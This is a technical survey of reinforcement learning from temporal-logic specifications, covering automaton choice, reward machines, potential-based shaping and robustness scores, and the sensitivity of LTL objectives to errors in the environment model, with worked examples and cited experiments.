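Every deterministic automaton is good for MDPs, because it leaves nothing to guess. Most learning methods use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have an initial part that may involve guessing and a final part that doesn't. The final part contains all the accepting moves and has no way back to the initial part. The automaton for FG charger is an example. Not every limit-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs, but the usual constructions produce ones that are. Manganaris and colleagues date the first rewards based on such automata to 2019.

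Guessing is possible because, as Schewe and colleagues explain, a run of a finite MDP will almost surely end up in a set of states that it never leaves, where the same situations keep recurring. The policy can wait until then and base its guess on what it will keep seeing. In a game, however, an opponent could wait for the guess and then make it wrong.

Allowing guesses can also make automata much smaller. Schewe and colleagues construct a family of good-for-MDPs automata with n + 2 states whose smallest deterministic Büchi equivalents have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. For n = 11, that is 13 states compared with at least 1,024.

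However, a designer cannot assume that the automaton a compiler produces is good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues tested 1,000 random formulas, of which 315 had deterministic Büchi automata. They showed that Spot's automata for another 115 were good for MDPs. Their method ran out of time on 69 and could not establish the property for the other 501, though those automata may still have it. Schewe and colleagues later gave an algorithm that decides whether an automaton is good for MDPs, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. They also proved the problem PSPACE-hard, so a fast general test is unlikely. It is safer to use a construction that guarantees the property.

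### Why some suitable automata are easier to learn with

The guarantee is about the best policy in the product, which a learner may never find. At the start of training, the learner chooses both its actions and its guesses at random, and it learns nothing from good behaviour if a bad guess cancels the reward. Hahn and colleagues identify three features of an automaton that help: few branches, cautiousness and forgiveness.

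The fewer options an automaton offers at each guess, the sooner a learner guessing at random finds a reward, on average. Suppose a task needs five correct guesses in a row before the learner sees any reward. With two equally likely options each time, random guessing succeeds with probability 1/2⁵, or 1/32. With eight options, the probability is 1/8⁵, or 1/32,768. If each attempt takes a second, the first success comes after about half a minute on average with two options and about nine hours with eight. Hahn and colleagues therefore designed "slim" automata, which never offer more than two options. But a slim automaton built from an n-state one can have up to 3ⁿ states.

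One test of the trade-off is a task called "milk". A container holds 12 units, and the environment's only action removes one. The formula refers to five conditions: the level is above 0, above 1, above 2, above 3, or exactly 0. These cannot all last, because an empty container contradicts the first four, so the task amounts to having one of them hold for good. Since there is only one action, the learner only has to learn the automaton's guesses. It must not commit to a condition such as "above 3" while the level is still falling. With the same training settings, the learner found the optimal policy using the slim automaton, which had 275 states, but failed using the limit-deterministic one, which had 7.

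A cautious automaton gives the learner fewer opportunities to guess wrong. In "oddChocolates", the learner starts with five boxes of 12 chocolates, and each action takes one chocolate from a chosen box, or does nothing if that box is empty. The formula requires the total to become odd and stay odd forever. To satisfy it, the learner must empty a box, make the total odd, and then keep choosing the empty box. Until a box is empty, the total alternates between even and odd, so committing to "odd from now on" is always a mistake.

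The usual three-state automaton allows that commitment at any odd total. Even the fastest route to an empty box passes six odd totals, from 59 down to 49, so a learner that commits or waits with equal probability waits at all six with probability 1/64. Random exploration usually takes longer to empty a box, so its odds are worse. Hahn and colleagues' four-state automaton allows the commitment only after two odd totals in a row, which cannot happen until a box is empty. The learner reliably found an optimal policy with four states but not with three.

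A forgiving automaton lets the learner recover from a wrong guess. For the formula (FG x) ∨ (GF y), which means that x eventually holds forever or y keeps recurring, a typical limit-deterministic automaton requires a permanent choice between the two halves. Hahn and colleagues built an environment where early observations suggest the wrong choice. In one branch, the learner sees x for about 50 steps on average, after which x never occurs again and the learner can succeed only by making y recur. In another, it sees y first and must then make x hold forever. They wrote a forgiving automaton by hand that allows repeated attempts at either half. A slim automaton, which lets the learner recover from only one of the two mistakes, gave results between those of the other two.

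The largest test used cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The formula combined (FG x) ∨ (GF y) with "always safe". On the left two thirds of the track, the labels alternated between x and y, so the cart could satisfy the formula by staying there and balancing the pole. The right third was always labelled y, but reaching it meant crossing a barrier, and the crossing failed with probability 1/3. Hahn and colleagues compared a limit-deterministic automaton with 4 states, a slim one with 8, and a handmade forgiving one with 4. They trained with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps, and used the same settings for each automaton. From the learning curves, averaged over three runs per automaton, they concluded that the choice of automaton matters.

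Three runs are too few to measure the size of the difference, since deep reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. The small tasks were also built to expose a particular weakness, and each used one fixed set of training settings. A different exploration rate might have let the learner succeed with the 7-state automaton in "milk". The results rule out choosing an automaton by its number of states alone, but they don't show how often the choice matters for formulas that designers actually write.

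### Avoiding guesses or undoing them

One way around the problem is to return to deterministic Rabin automata and change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. A reward based only on the current move in the environment still isn't enough. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, that visit doesn't change an infinite average, so a car that visits once and then drives around forever gets the same score as one that never visits.

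The solution is a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that gives a reward on each transition. For the petrol station, it can count visits as none, one, or more than one, and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. A car that visits once now averages 1 per step, while a car that never visits averages 0. The paper proves that such a machine exists for every LTL formula and every finite set of environment states and actions, and that it can be built without knowing the transition probabilities. The machine is deterministic, so the learner doesn't have to guess which transition to take. But it must read the environment's states and actions, because earlier work had shown that labels alone are not enough. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to get close.

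Another approach keeps the guesses but lets the learner undo them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) adds an action that returns the automaton to its starting state for a penalty. For "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the usual automaton cannot switch halves once the learner has committed to one. The reset action allows the switch, so it provides forgiveness without a handmade automaton.

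The penalty for resetting must be large enough to make violating the formula less rewarding than satisfying it. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula and makes an accepting move every ten steps, for an average reward of 0.1 per step. Another policy violates the formula, but makes accepting moves on half of its steps and resets on a tenth of them. With a penalty of 1, the violating policy averages 0.4 and earns more than the satisfying one. With any penalty above 4, it earns less. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always exists for the tasks they cover, but its size depends on the environment.

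The method requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a formula that stays true when any finite sequence of steps is added to the start of a satisfying run. FG charger meets the second requirement. The running example, F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, does not, because a single hazard at the start makes it false and resetting the automaton cannot undo that.

Kazemi and colleagues also varied the settings, sampling 200 combinations for each method and task and training for 10 million steps on each. When training ran without returning to the starting position, two earlier methods had no successful combination on many tasks, while the new method had at least some on every task. With regular restarts and hand-tuned settings, the new method was faster on some tasks and slower on others. It took 0.99 seconds on a small frozen-lake task, against 20.23 and 9.88 for the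 older methods, but 16.43 seconds on a larger grid, against 3.45 and 3.09. Repeating the "milk" comparison with sampled settings would show whether the 7-state automaton fails generally or only at the values Hahn and colleagues used.

An automaton can also make its guesses at random. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025) studies automata for which a random rule accepts, with probability 1, every run that the automaton accepts. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* that one class of such automata is safe to combine with an MDP. The product then has only the environment's own actions, so the learner no longer has to discover which guess to make. They use these automata as a step towards smaller good-for-MDPs automata, in order to speed up planning, where the software knows the transition probabilities and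 can work backwards from success. As "Milk" and "oddChocolates" show, the smaller automaton may be worse for a learner that has to explore forwards.

### Why finite runs are safer

For finite runs, every LTLf formula has a deterministic automaton, so the learner never has to guess which transition to take. The smallest such automaton is unique, apart from the names of its states. In it, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations satisfy the formula after both. The states therefore depend only on which runs satisfy the formula, and rewording the formula without changing those runs gives the same automaton.

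For F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, the groups are histories with a hazard, histories with a goal and no hazard, and histories with neither, which correspond to the failed, reached and pending states from the first example. If a designer writes ¬F hazard instead of G ¬hazard, or adds a clause that is always true, such as "eventually key or always not key", the compiler may produce a larger automaton, but minimising it gives the same three states. With a sparse acceptance reward, the learner then faces the same problem whichever wording the designer chose.

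Equivalent formulas over finite runs are guaranteed to produce the same automaton only if the software minimises it. Tools that rewrite the remaining formula after each label can treat equivalent formulas as different states unless they check for equivalence. Minimisation doesn't give this guarantee for infinite runs, because a formula can have several different smallest Büchi automata.

Minimising also removes only differences that no conceivable run could reveal. The until formula ¬hazard U goal and the running formula therefore have different smallest automata, even in an environment where the same runs satisfy both. The extra distinctions don't affect which runs succeed in that environment, so they do no harm with a sparse reward, but they can matter once the designer rewards progress.

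### How progress rewards bring the structure back

Many methods use shaping to reward progress through the automaton. A simple version gives a bonus whenever the automaton moves to a state that is fewer transitions from acceptance. The reward therefore depends on the automaton's graph, and even the smallest automaton can be misleading.

The smallest automaton for the task "eventually a and eventually b" starts in a state where neither has occurred. From there, a label containing both a and b leads to success in one move. The automaton has this move even if no place in the environment is both a and b. After the agent reaches a, success is still one move away, so reaching a earns no bonus. If the designer adds the clause G ¬(a ∧ b), "never a and b at once", every run in such an environment already satisfies it. But a label with both now leads to failure, so success starts two moves away, and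 reaching a earns a bonus.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two policies. The safe policy always reaches a but can never reach b. The risky policy reaches a and then b with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches neither. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0.5 for each move closer to success. Rewards are not discounted. The table gives the expected returns.

| Reward | Safe policy | Risky policy |
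|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0 | 0.2 |
| With bonus, original formula | 0 | 0.3 |
| With bonus, extra clause added | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| With potential-based shaping, extra clause added | 0 | 0.2 |

The extra clause rules out nothing that could happen, but with it the bonus makes the safe policy optimal, even though that policy never completes the task. Bozkurt and colleagues warn more generally that dense rewards based on rules of thumb can compromise the correctness of an LTL objective.

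Potential-based shaping, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(x), called the potential, to each product state x. In the example, the potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 after a or b, and 1 after both. When the learner moves from x to x′, it receives γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) in addition to the ordinary reward. This term adds reward when the learner moves towards success and subtracts reward when it moves back.

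Over an episode of H steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\right) = \gamma^H\Phi(x_H) - \Phi(x_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(x₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and the optimal ones remain optimal. On infinite runs with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero and the same argument applies.

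Setting the final potential to zero is easy to forget. In the example, the safe policy gains 0.5 when it reaches a and must lose the same amount when the episode ends. If the software leaves out that deduction, the safe policy again scores 0.5 and the risky one 0.4.

The proof covers which policies are optimal, but not how quickly a learner finds one or which of several optimal policies it finds. A poor potential can misdirect exploration for a long time, so the automaton's structure may still affect the result when training is limited. The structure also matters with a sparse reward if the policy is a neural network that takes the automaton as input.

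### Reward machines that are only nearly right

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives some evidence on how closely a reward machine has to match the intended task. Its machines read the environment's state directly, through conditions such as "x is at least 2 and below 3", so they need no labelling function. One of the paper's algorithms also learns the machine. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the environment gives. After a mismatch, a constraint solver searches for a machine with as few states as possible that fits every run that has produced a mismatch.

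In one task, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. When Krug and Neider supplied the conditions, the learned machine had one state fewer than the original. The original moves to a separate final state after giving the reward of 10, while the learned machine stays in the same state and would give the reward again if the robot continued. The episode ends at that point, so the two machines give the same rewards on every run that can occur. Krug and Neider call such machines almost surely equivalent. In the grid version of the task, the learner reached the best possible score.

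In a version with continuous positions, the algorithm also had to find the boundaries of the offices. It misplaced some of them by at most about 0.002 units in a space of 15 by 11. A robot can land between the true boundary and the misplaced one, so this machine was not equivalent to the original even on the runs that occur. The learner still reached a good score with it, though not the best possible one. The misplaced boundaries may not be the reason, because learners that had the correct machine also fell short of the best score in the continuous tasks.

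## Choosing a numerical score

With a sparse acceptance reward, a run that misses the goal by a centimetre gets the same reward as one where the robot never moves. A robustness score distinguishes such runs, so the learner can improve before its first success. But software computes the score clause by clause from the formula as written, without first removing differences in wording as minimising an automaton would. Two equivalent formulas can therefore give the same run different rewards.

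### How the standard score works

The standard score starts with basic conditions, which compare a quantity with a threshold. "s is below 10" scores 10 − s, which is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. The score of a larger formula comes from the scores of its parts. At time t,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big)\\
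\rho(\varphi \vee \psi, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big)\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi, t'),\, \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" formula gets the worst score among its parts, and an "or" formula gets the best. "Always" gets the worst score in its time window, and "eventually" gets the best. For "φ until ψ", the software tries each moment at which ψ could hold, finds the worst score among ψ at that moment and φ at every earlier step, and keeps the best of these results.

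Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of a goal at some step and stay more than 0.5 m from a hazard throughout. Over three steps, its distances from the goal are 3, 0.4 and 2 m, so "eventually near the goal" scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Its distances from the hazard are 2, 0.7 and 1.5 m, so "always clear of the hazard" scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The whole task scores 0.2, the lower of the two.

A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score guarantees that it doesn't. Researchers call this property soundness. The size of the score is harder to interpret. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) compares the score with the true distance to violation, which is how far the points of a satisfying run could shift before the run might break the formula. This distance depends only on which runs satisfy the formula,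 so it is the same for all equivalent formulas, but it is usually hard to compute. The standard score can understate this distance but never overstate it, provided that the score of each basic condition is itself a distance. Rescaling a condition, as in the earlier example of "2s is below 20", can break this guarantee.

### An equivalent formula with a different score

The formula "(p and q) or (p and not q)" is equivalent to plain "p", since q is either true or false. If p and q also stand for the scores of the two conditions, the longer formula scores

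$$\max\big(\min(p, q),\, \min(p, -q)\big) = \min\big(p,\, \max(q, -q)\big) = \min(p, |q|).$$

With p = 5 and q = 0.1, the longer formula scores 0.1 and the shorter one scores 5. The longer formula therefore rewards the learner for moving q away from zero in either direction, although q is irrelevant to the task. When p is negative, both formulas score p, so their scores differ only in runs that satisfy p.

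In an environment with chance events, this difference can lead to a less reliable policy. Suppose a drone must stay below a height limit. Let p be its distance in metres below the limit, and q its distance in metres east of a line on the ground. The drone can hover in one of two places. At 0.1 m east of the line, the air is still and the drone always stays 5 m below the limit. At 5 m east, it stays 5 m below the limit in nine episodes out of ten, but in the tenth a gust lifts it 1 m above the limit.

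| Hovering place | Chance of satisfying the formula | Expected score, short formula | Expected score, long formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Gusty air | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The best policy hovers in still air when the short formula is the reward, but with the long formula it hovers in the gusty place and breaks the limit in a tenth of episodes. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails may have a higher expected score than one that always succeeds narrowly.

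The long formula causes a different problem if the drone has to cross the line. A drone that moves at most 0.2 m per step must be within 0.1 m of the line at some step as it crosses. If the formula must always hold, no run that crosses can score above 0.1, so flying more than 0.1 m below the limit does not raise the learner's score.

### Which rewrites keep the score

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used proof-checking software to establish which laws of logic hold for scores built from minimum and maximum. According to their results, a designer can safely

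- repeat a clause, or delete a repeated one
- change the order or the bracketing of clauses joined by "and", or of clauses joined by "or"
- distribute "and" over "or", turning "p and (q or r)" into "(p and q) or (p and r)"
- apply De Morgan's laws, turning "not (p and q)" into "not p or not q"
- shorten "p or (p and q)" to "p".

The proofs don't cover temporal operators, but the same laws apply in discrete time with bounded windows, because there the operators only take minimums and maximums over more terms. Replacing ¬F hazard with G ¬hazard leaves the score unchanged, and so does splitting a ten-second "always" into two five-second ones.

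The rewrites that can change the score are those that treat "q or not q" as true, or "q and not q" as false. The constant "true" scores infinity, but "q or not q" scores only |q|. The drone's long formula comes from the short one by adding "and (q or not q)" to p, which changes the score, and then distributing "and" over "or", which does not.

This can happen even when the designer adds nothing irrelevant. Suppose a robot must keep its arm down in the east half of a room and move slowly in the west half. The designer can write this as two rules, "(not east or arm down) and (east or slow)", or as two cases, "(east and arm down) or (not east and slow)". The same runs satisfy both. If the robot is 0.1 m into the east half and satisfies "arm down" and "slow" with a margin of 5 each, it scores 5 under the rules and 0.1 under the cases. A learner rewarded with the score from the cases therefore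 has a reason to keep away from the middle of the room.

Distributing the two rules gives four alternatives: the two cases, "arm down and slow", and the impossible "east and not east". The result still scores 5 because "arm down and slow" scores 5. Deleting that alternative lowers the score to 0.1, even though any run that meets it also meets one of the two cases.

Temporal clauses that are always true can do the same. Adding "eventually key or always not key" to a task does not change the minimised automaton. But under the standard score, the clause is worth |k|, where k is the highest score that "key" reaches during the run. A run in which the robot only just reaches or only just misses the key therefore scores close to zero at best, however well it does everything else.

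### Replacing the minimum

Many rewrites of a specification leave the minimum unchanged, but the minimum can hide progress. If three clauses score −1, −2 and −3, improving either of the first two leaves the minimum at −3. If all three score −2, improving any one of them alone leaves it at −2. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem and looks for a better way to combine the scores of clauses joined by "and". Three properties of the combined score, written A(ρ₁, …, ρₙ), matter most here.

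- Idempotence: clauses with the same score ρ have the combined score ρ.
- Associativity: the bracketing of the clauses makes no difference.
- Shadow-lifting: when all clauses have the same nonzero score, a small improvement in any one of them raises the combined score. Formally, ∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 at that point, for every i.

No score can have idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting all at once. Suppose the three clauses in one set score 1, 1 and 1 + ε, and the three in another score 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Idempotence and associativity together mean that duplicates can be removed, so both sets reduce to 1 and 1 + ε and must have the same score. But with shadow-lifting the second set should score higher, because two of its clauses are above 1 and only one is in the first set.

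A designer therefore has to give up one of the properties. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked by computer which of the properties different ways of scoring "and" have. Varnai and Dimarogonas had proved shadow-lifting for their own score in only one of two cases, and Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues completed the proof.

| How "and" combines scores | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
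|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Product, for scores from 0 to 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Sum, for scores of 0 or below (the logic DL2) | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz: p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative | no | yes | no |
| Yager, a family that includes Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's smooth average | yes | no | yes |

If the score of a conjunction is the sum of its clauses' scores, repeating a clause increases its weight. In DL2, a satisfied clause scores 0 and a violated one scores minus its shortfall. Suppose one run satisfies q but misses p by 2, and another satisfies p but misses q by 3. Under "p and q" they score −2 and −3, so the first is better. Under "p and p and q" they score −4 and −3, so the second is better. Multiplying the scores has the same problem, since a clause that scores 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.25 when it appears twice.

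The smooth average gives most weight to the worst clause. When every clause holds, its formula is

$$A(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\nu\,\frac{\rho_i - \rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\min}}\right).$$

The worst clause has weight 1, and better ones have smaller weights. A larger ν makes the weights fall faster. A similar formula covers runs that violate a clause and keeps their scores negative.

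Although this score is idempotent, repeating one clause among several still changes it. With ν = 3, a run with p = 1 and q = 2 scores 1.047 on "p and q" and 1.024 on "p and p and q". A second run with p = q = 1.03 scores 1.03 on both, so repeating p reverses which run scores higher. Moving the brackets also changes the score. If p, q and r score 1, 1 and 2, then "(p and q) and r" scores 1.047 and "p and (q and r)" scores 1.022. These differences are small because at ν = 3 the score stays near the minimum.

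Shadow-lifting applies only where the clauses are tied. Elsewhere, improving one clause can lower the smooth average. For example, if one clause stays at −1 while the other rises from −0.5 to 1, going from violated to satisfied, the average falls from −0.93 to almost −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any score meeting all their requirements, which also include soundness and a form of smoothness, must sometimes drop in this way.

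### Training with different scores

In 2020, Varnai and Dimarogonas compared three scores on one small task: the minimum, their smooth average, and an older score based on arithmetic and geometric means (AGM). A simulated robot started midway between two circular regions and had to visit each repeatedly, at most four seconds apart. It could attempt this in two ways but was fast enough for only one. They also varied how strongly a built-in controller guided the robot towards the right solution. The table shows the share of 25 runs that found that solution.

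| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Smooth average | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the smooth average worked, it led to a satisfying run 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. Without guidance, it worked in 15 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum, though the gap could be due to chance. AGM also has the shadow-lifting property but did worst, so that property alone doesn't make a score good for learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM rewards large gains in single clauses too generously.

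Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, tested five scores on six simulated walking, running and swimming robots. Most of the formulas required the robot to reach a certain forward speed at some moment in each short time window and to keep its body within safe limits. Their own score, called SSS, takes the average of the clauses and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap δ between the best and the worst:

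$$A(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n) = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i - \delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n}.$$

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1, and μ is a parameter set to 0.3. The fifth score, log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation of the minimum. The table gives the average distance in metres that each trained robot covered.

| Robot | Minimum | AGM | Log-sum-exp | Smooth average | SSS |
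|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

SSS came first every time, and its policies kept to the safety limits in at least 99 of 100 tests. But the averages come from repeated tests of trained policies, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. That variation may be large, because in another experiment in the same paper, HalfCheetah covered 416 m with SSS after the same million training steps, which would put SSS behind the smooth average. Singh and Saha also tuned the settings of SSS on these robots but took the settings of the smooth average and log-sum-exp from earlier papers.

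The formulas also left distance mostly unspecified. Policies trained with the minimum did at least as well on the standard score as those trained with SSS on four of the six robots. The Swimmer trained with the minimum ended up 1.6 m behind its starting point, while the one trained with SSS went 7.2 m forward, yet both had an average margin of 0.37. The formula permits this because it requires forward speed only at some moment in each window. So the choice of score mainly affected behavior that the formulas didn't specify.

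SSS is not sound, which makes it unusually sensitive to how a formula is written. A run with p = −1 and q = 3 violates "p and q" and scores −0.82, but under "p and q and q" it scores +0.45. A run that satisfies both clauses by 0.3 scores about 0.3 under either formula, so repeating q makes the violating run score higher. Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound, because a learner can reach good behaviour even if its reward is always negative. That is true when all scores shift by the same amount, but here repeating q changes which run scores higher.

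Singh and Saha also varied a single threshold in the Hopper's formula, which set how much forward progress it had to make. With the threshold at 0.1, the trained robot covered 15.9 m, and at 0.5 it covered 20.7 m. At 1, it went nowhere and broke the safety limits in all 100 tests. They attribute this to the higher threshold forcing the robot to jump too fast and fall. Another possible cause is that a higher threshold lowers the reward at every step. A Hopper episode normally ends when the robot falls, so if most steps bring a negative reward, falling early can give a higher total reward.

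### Temporal Behavior Trees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner keep minimum and maximum but try to help the learner in other ways. They write tasks as Temporal Behavior Trees, which have STL formulas at the leaves and join them with nodes for doing things in order, in parallel, repeatedly or as alternatives. A sequence node splits the run in two at the most favourable point and takes the lower of the two scores. A parallel node that requires M of its branches to succeed takes the M-th highest score.

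For "at least three of these five targets", the node therefore takes the third-highest score. An ordinary formula for the same task lists all ten sets of three targets, but it gets the same score because the best set contains the three highest-scoring targets, and its minimum score is the third-highest. With a smooth average, the two versions would generally score differently.

During training, the reward at each step is the change in the tree's score for the run so far. Without discounting, these rewards sum to the final score minus the starting score. Once the agent violates an "always" rule, the score for that rule can never recover, so the learner gets no signal for returning to safety. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step at which the agent breaks such a rule. To counter shadowing, they also add a term that rewards progress in every branch of a parallel node.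 This term is a form of potential-based shaping and ends at zero, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The software also builds a curriculum from the tree, training the policy on each leaf before the whole task.

Each method had 20 training runs on each task. In one task, the agent had to visit a red cell and then a blue one on a small grid. With a reward based on the standard score alone, it succeeded in 100% of tests, compared with 2% with a sparse reward. When it had to repeat the sequence three times in a row, the rates were 100% and 0%. The minimum used in the standard score was therefore a good enough guide for these tasks.

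Reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles was harder. The standard score alone gave a success rate of 74% on a larger grid and 0% in a version with continuous movement, while the full method gave 85% and 64%. The term against shadowing did not contribute to these results, because it was switched off in the main experiments for tasks with safety rules. Switching it on gave 89% and 70%, increases too small to distinguish from chance. In the continuous task, success fell to 0% without the safety penalty and to 37% without the curriculum.

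The curriculum and the penalty both depend on how the designer draws the tree. A designer could write the obstacle task as a parallel node with two leaves, "eventually goal" and "always clear of hazards", or put both clauses into one leaf. The score is the same either way. But the software creates one training stage per leaf and applies the penalty only to leaves that are safety rules, so the single-leaf version would lose both the curriculum and the penalty. That would leave essentially the standard score alone, which never succeeded in the continuous task. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner did not run this comparison, but their results suggest that regrouping clauses could matter a great deal even when it doesn't change the score.

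Changing the discount inside the reward from 1 to 0.995 cut success in the continuous task from 64% to 0%. With a discount of 0.995, an agent whose score stays at −4 receives a reward of 0.995 × (−4) + 4 = 0.02 at every step, before scaling. This small reward for staying put may have discouraged the agent from passing near the hazards.

### Choosing between them

The minimum is the safer choice when several people edit the formula or a language model writes it, because repeated clauses and stray brackets don't change the score. The designer still has to watch for clauses of the form "q or not q", and for case distinctions like the one about the two halves of the room. A smooth score makes more sense when a task has many clauses that the learner has to improve one at a time. In that case, it helps to first delete duplicate clauses and merge nested "and"s into a single list, then keep the formula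 in that form while comparing policies.

The smooth average also lets a designer choose a point in between. As ν grows, the score approaches the minimum, as Affeldt and colleagues proved by computer for the case where every clause holds. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest changing ν during training. A learner could then start with a low ν, which gives more credit for partial progress, and finish with a high ν, which makes the form of the formula matter less.

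## Allowing for errors in the model of the environment

A learner estimates the environment's probabilities from a limited number of runs, so its model of the environment is always slightly wrong. When the objective is a discounted reward, a small enough error does little harm. When the objective is an LTL formula over infinite runs, an arbitrarily small error can lead to a policy that always fails even though a perfect one exists. This can happen even if the formula, the automaton and the score are all as the designer intended.

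### How a tiny error can reverse the best policy

As mentioned earlier, Alur and colleagues call a specification φ robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model is still near-optimal in the real environment. In symbols, for every real environment M and every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(M', \varphi) \subseteq \Pi^{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}}(M, \varphi)$$

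for every model M′ whose transition probabilities are all within δ of the true ones. The left side is the set of policies that are optimal in the model, and the right side is the set that come within ε of the best possible value in the real environment.

The counterexample uses the formula "always safe" and an agent with two actions. Action a₁ keeps the agent in its safe starting state with probability p₁ and otherwise sends it permanently to an unsafe state. Action a₂ leads to the unsafe state with probability p₂ and otherwise to another safe state, which the agent never leaves. If p₁ and p₂ are both exactly 1, a₁ never fails and a₂ always does, so the agent should repeat a₁ forever.

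Suppose the learner estimates both probabilities at 0.999. In its model, repeating a₁ eventually fails with probability 1, while a₂ succeeds with probability 0.001, so the optimal policy takes a₂. In the real environment that policy succeeds with probability 0, although another policy would succeed with probability 1. The same reversal occurs with an estimate of 0.999999, and no margin δ is small enough to prevent it.

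A learner that only counts outcomes would not make this mistake, because it would never see a₁ fail. It is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a rare failure as impossible.

Turning the formula into a discounted reward does not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no conversion always carries near-optimal policies for the reward back to near-optimal policies for the formula, provided that each step of the converted environment uses a bounded number of steps of the original. If such a conversion existed, a small error in the original environment would cause only a small error in the converted one. A policy learned with that error would still be near-optimal for the discounted reward, and therefore for the formula. That would make "always safe" robust, which contradicts the counterexample.

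### How the horizon changes the best action

Suppose a robot fails if it ever touches a hazard. It can stay where it is or cross to a shelter. Crossing fails immediately with probability 0.2, and otherwise the robot is safe for good. Staying fails with probability 0.001 at each step, but the robot has tried it for 500 steps without a failure, which has a 61% chance of happening. It concludes that staying is perfectly safe and chooses to stay.

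Whether that is the right choice depends on how long the robot has to remain safe.

| Steps required | Chance of success if the robot stays | Chance of success if it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.8 |
| 223 | just above 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 224 | 0.799 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.8 |

Staying is better up to 223 steps and worse from 224. Staying for a while and then crossing is never better than crossing at once, because the robot then faces the risks of both staying and crossing.

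The mistake lowers the chance of staying safe by almost nothing at 224 steps, about 0.43 at 1,000 steps and 0.8 on an infinite run. With a horizon of H steps, an error of δ in the failure probability changes this chance by at most Hδ. Keeping the change below 0.05 therefore requires an estimate accurate to within 0.0005 for 100 steps and 0.000005 for 10,000 steps. On an infinite run, only an exact estimate is enough in general.

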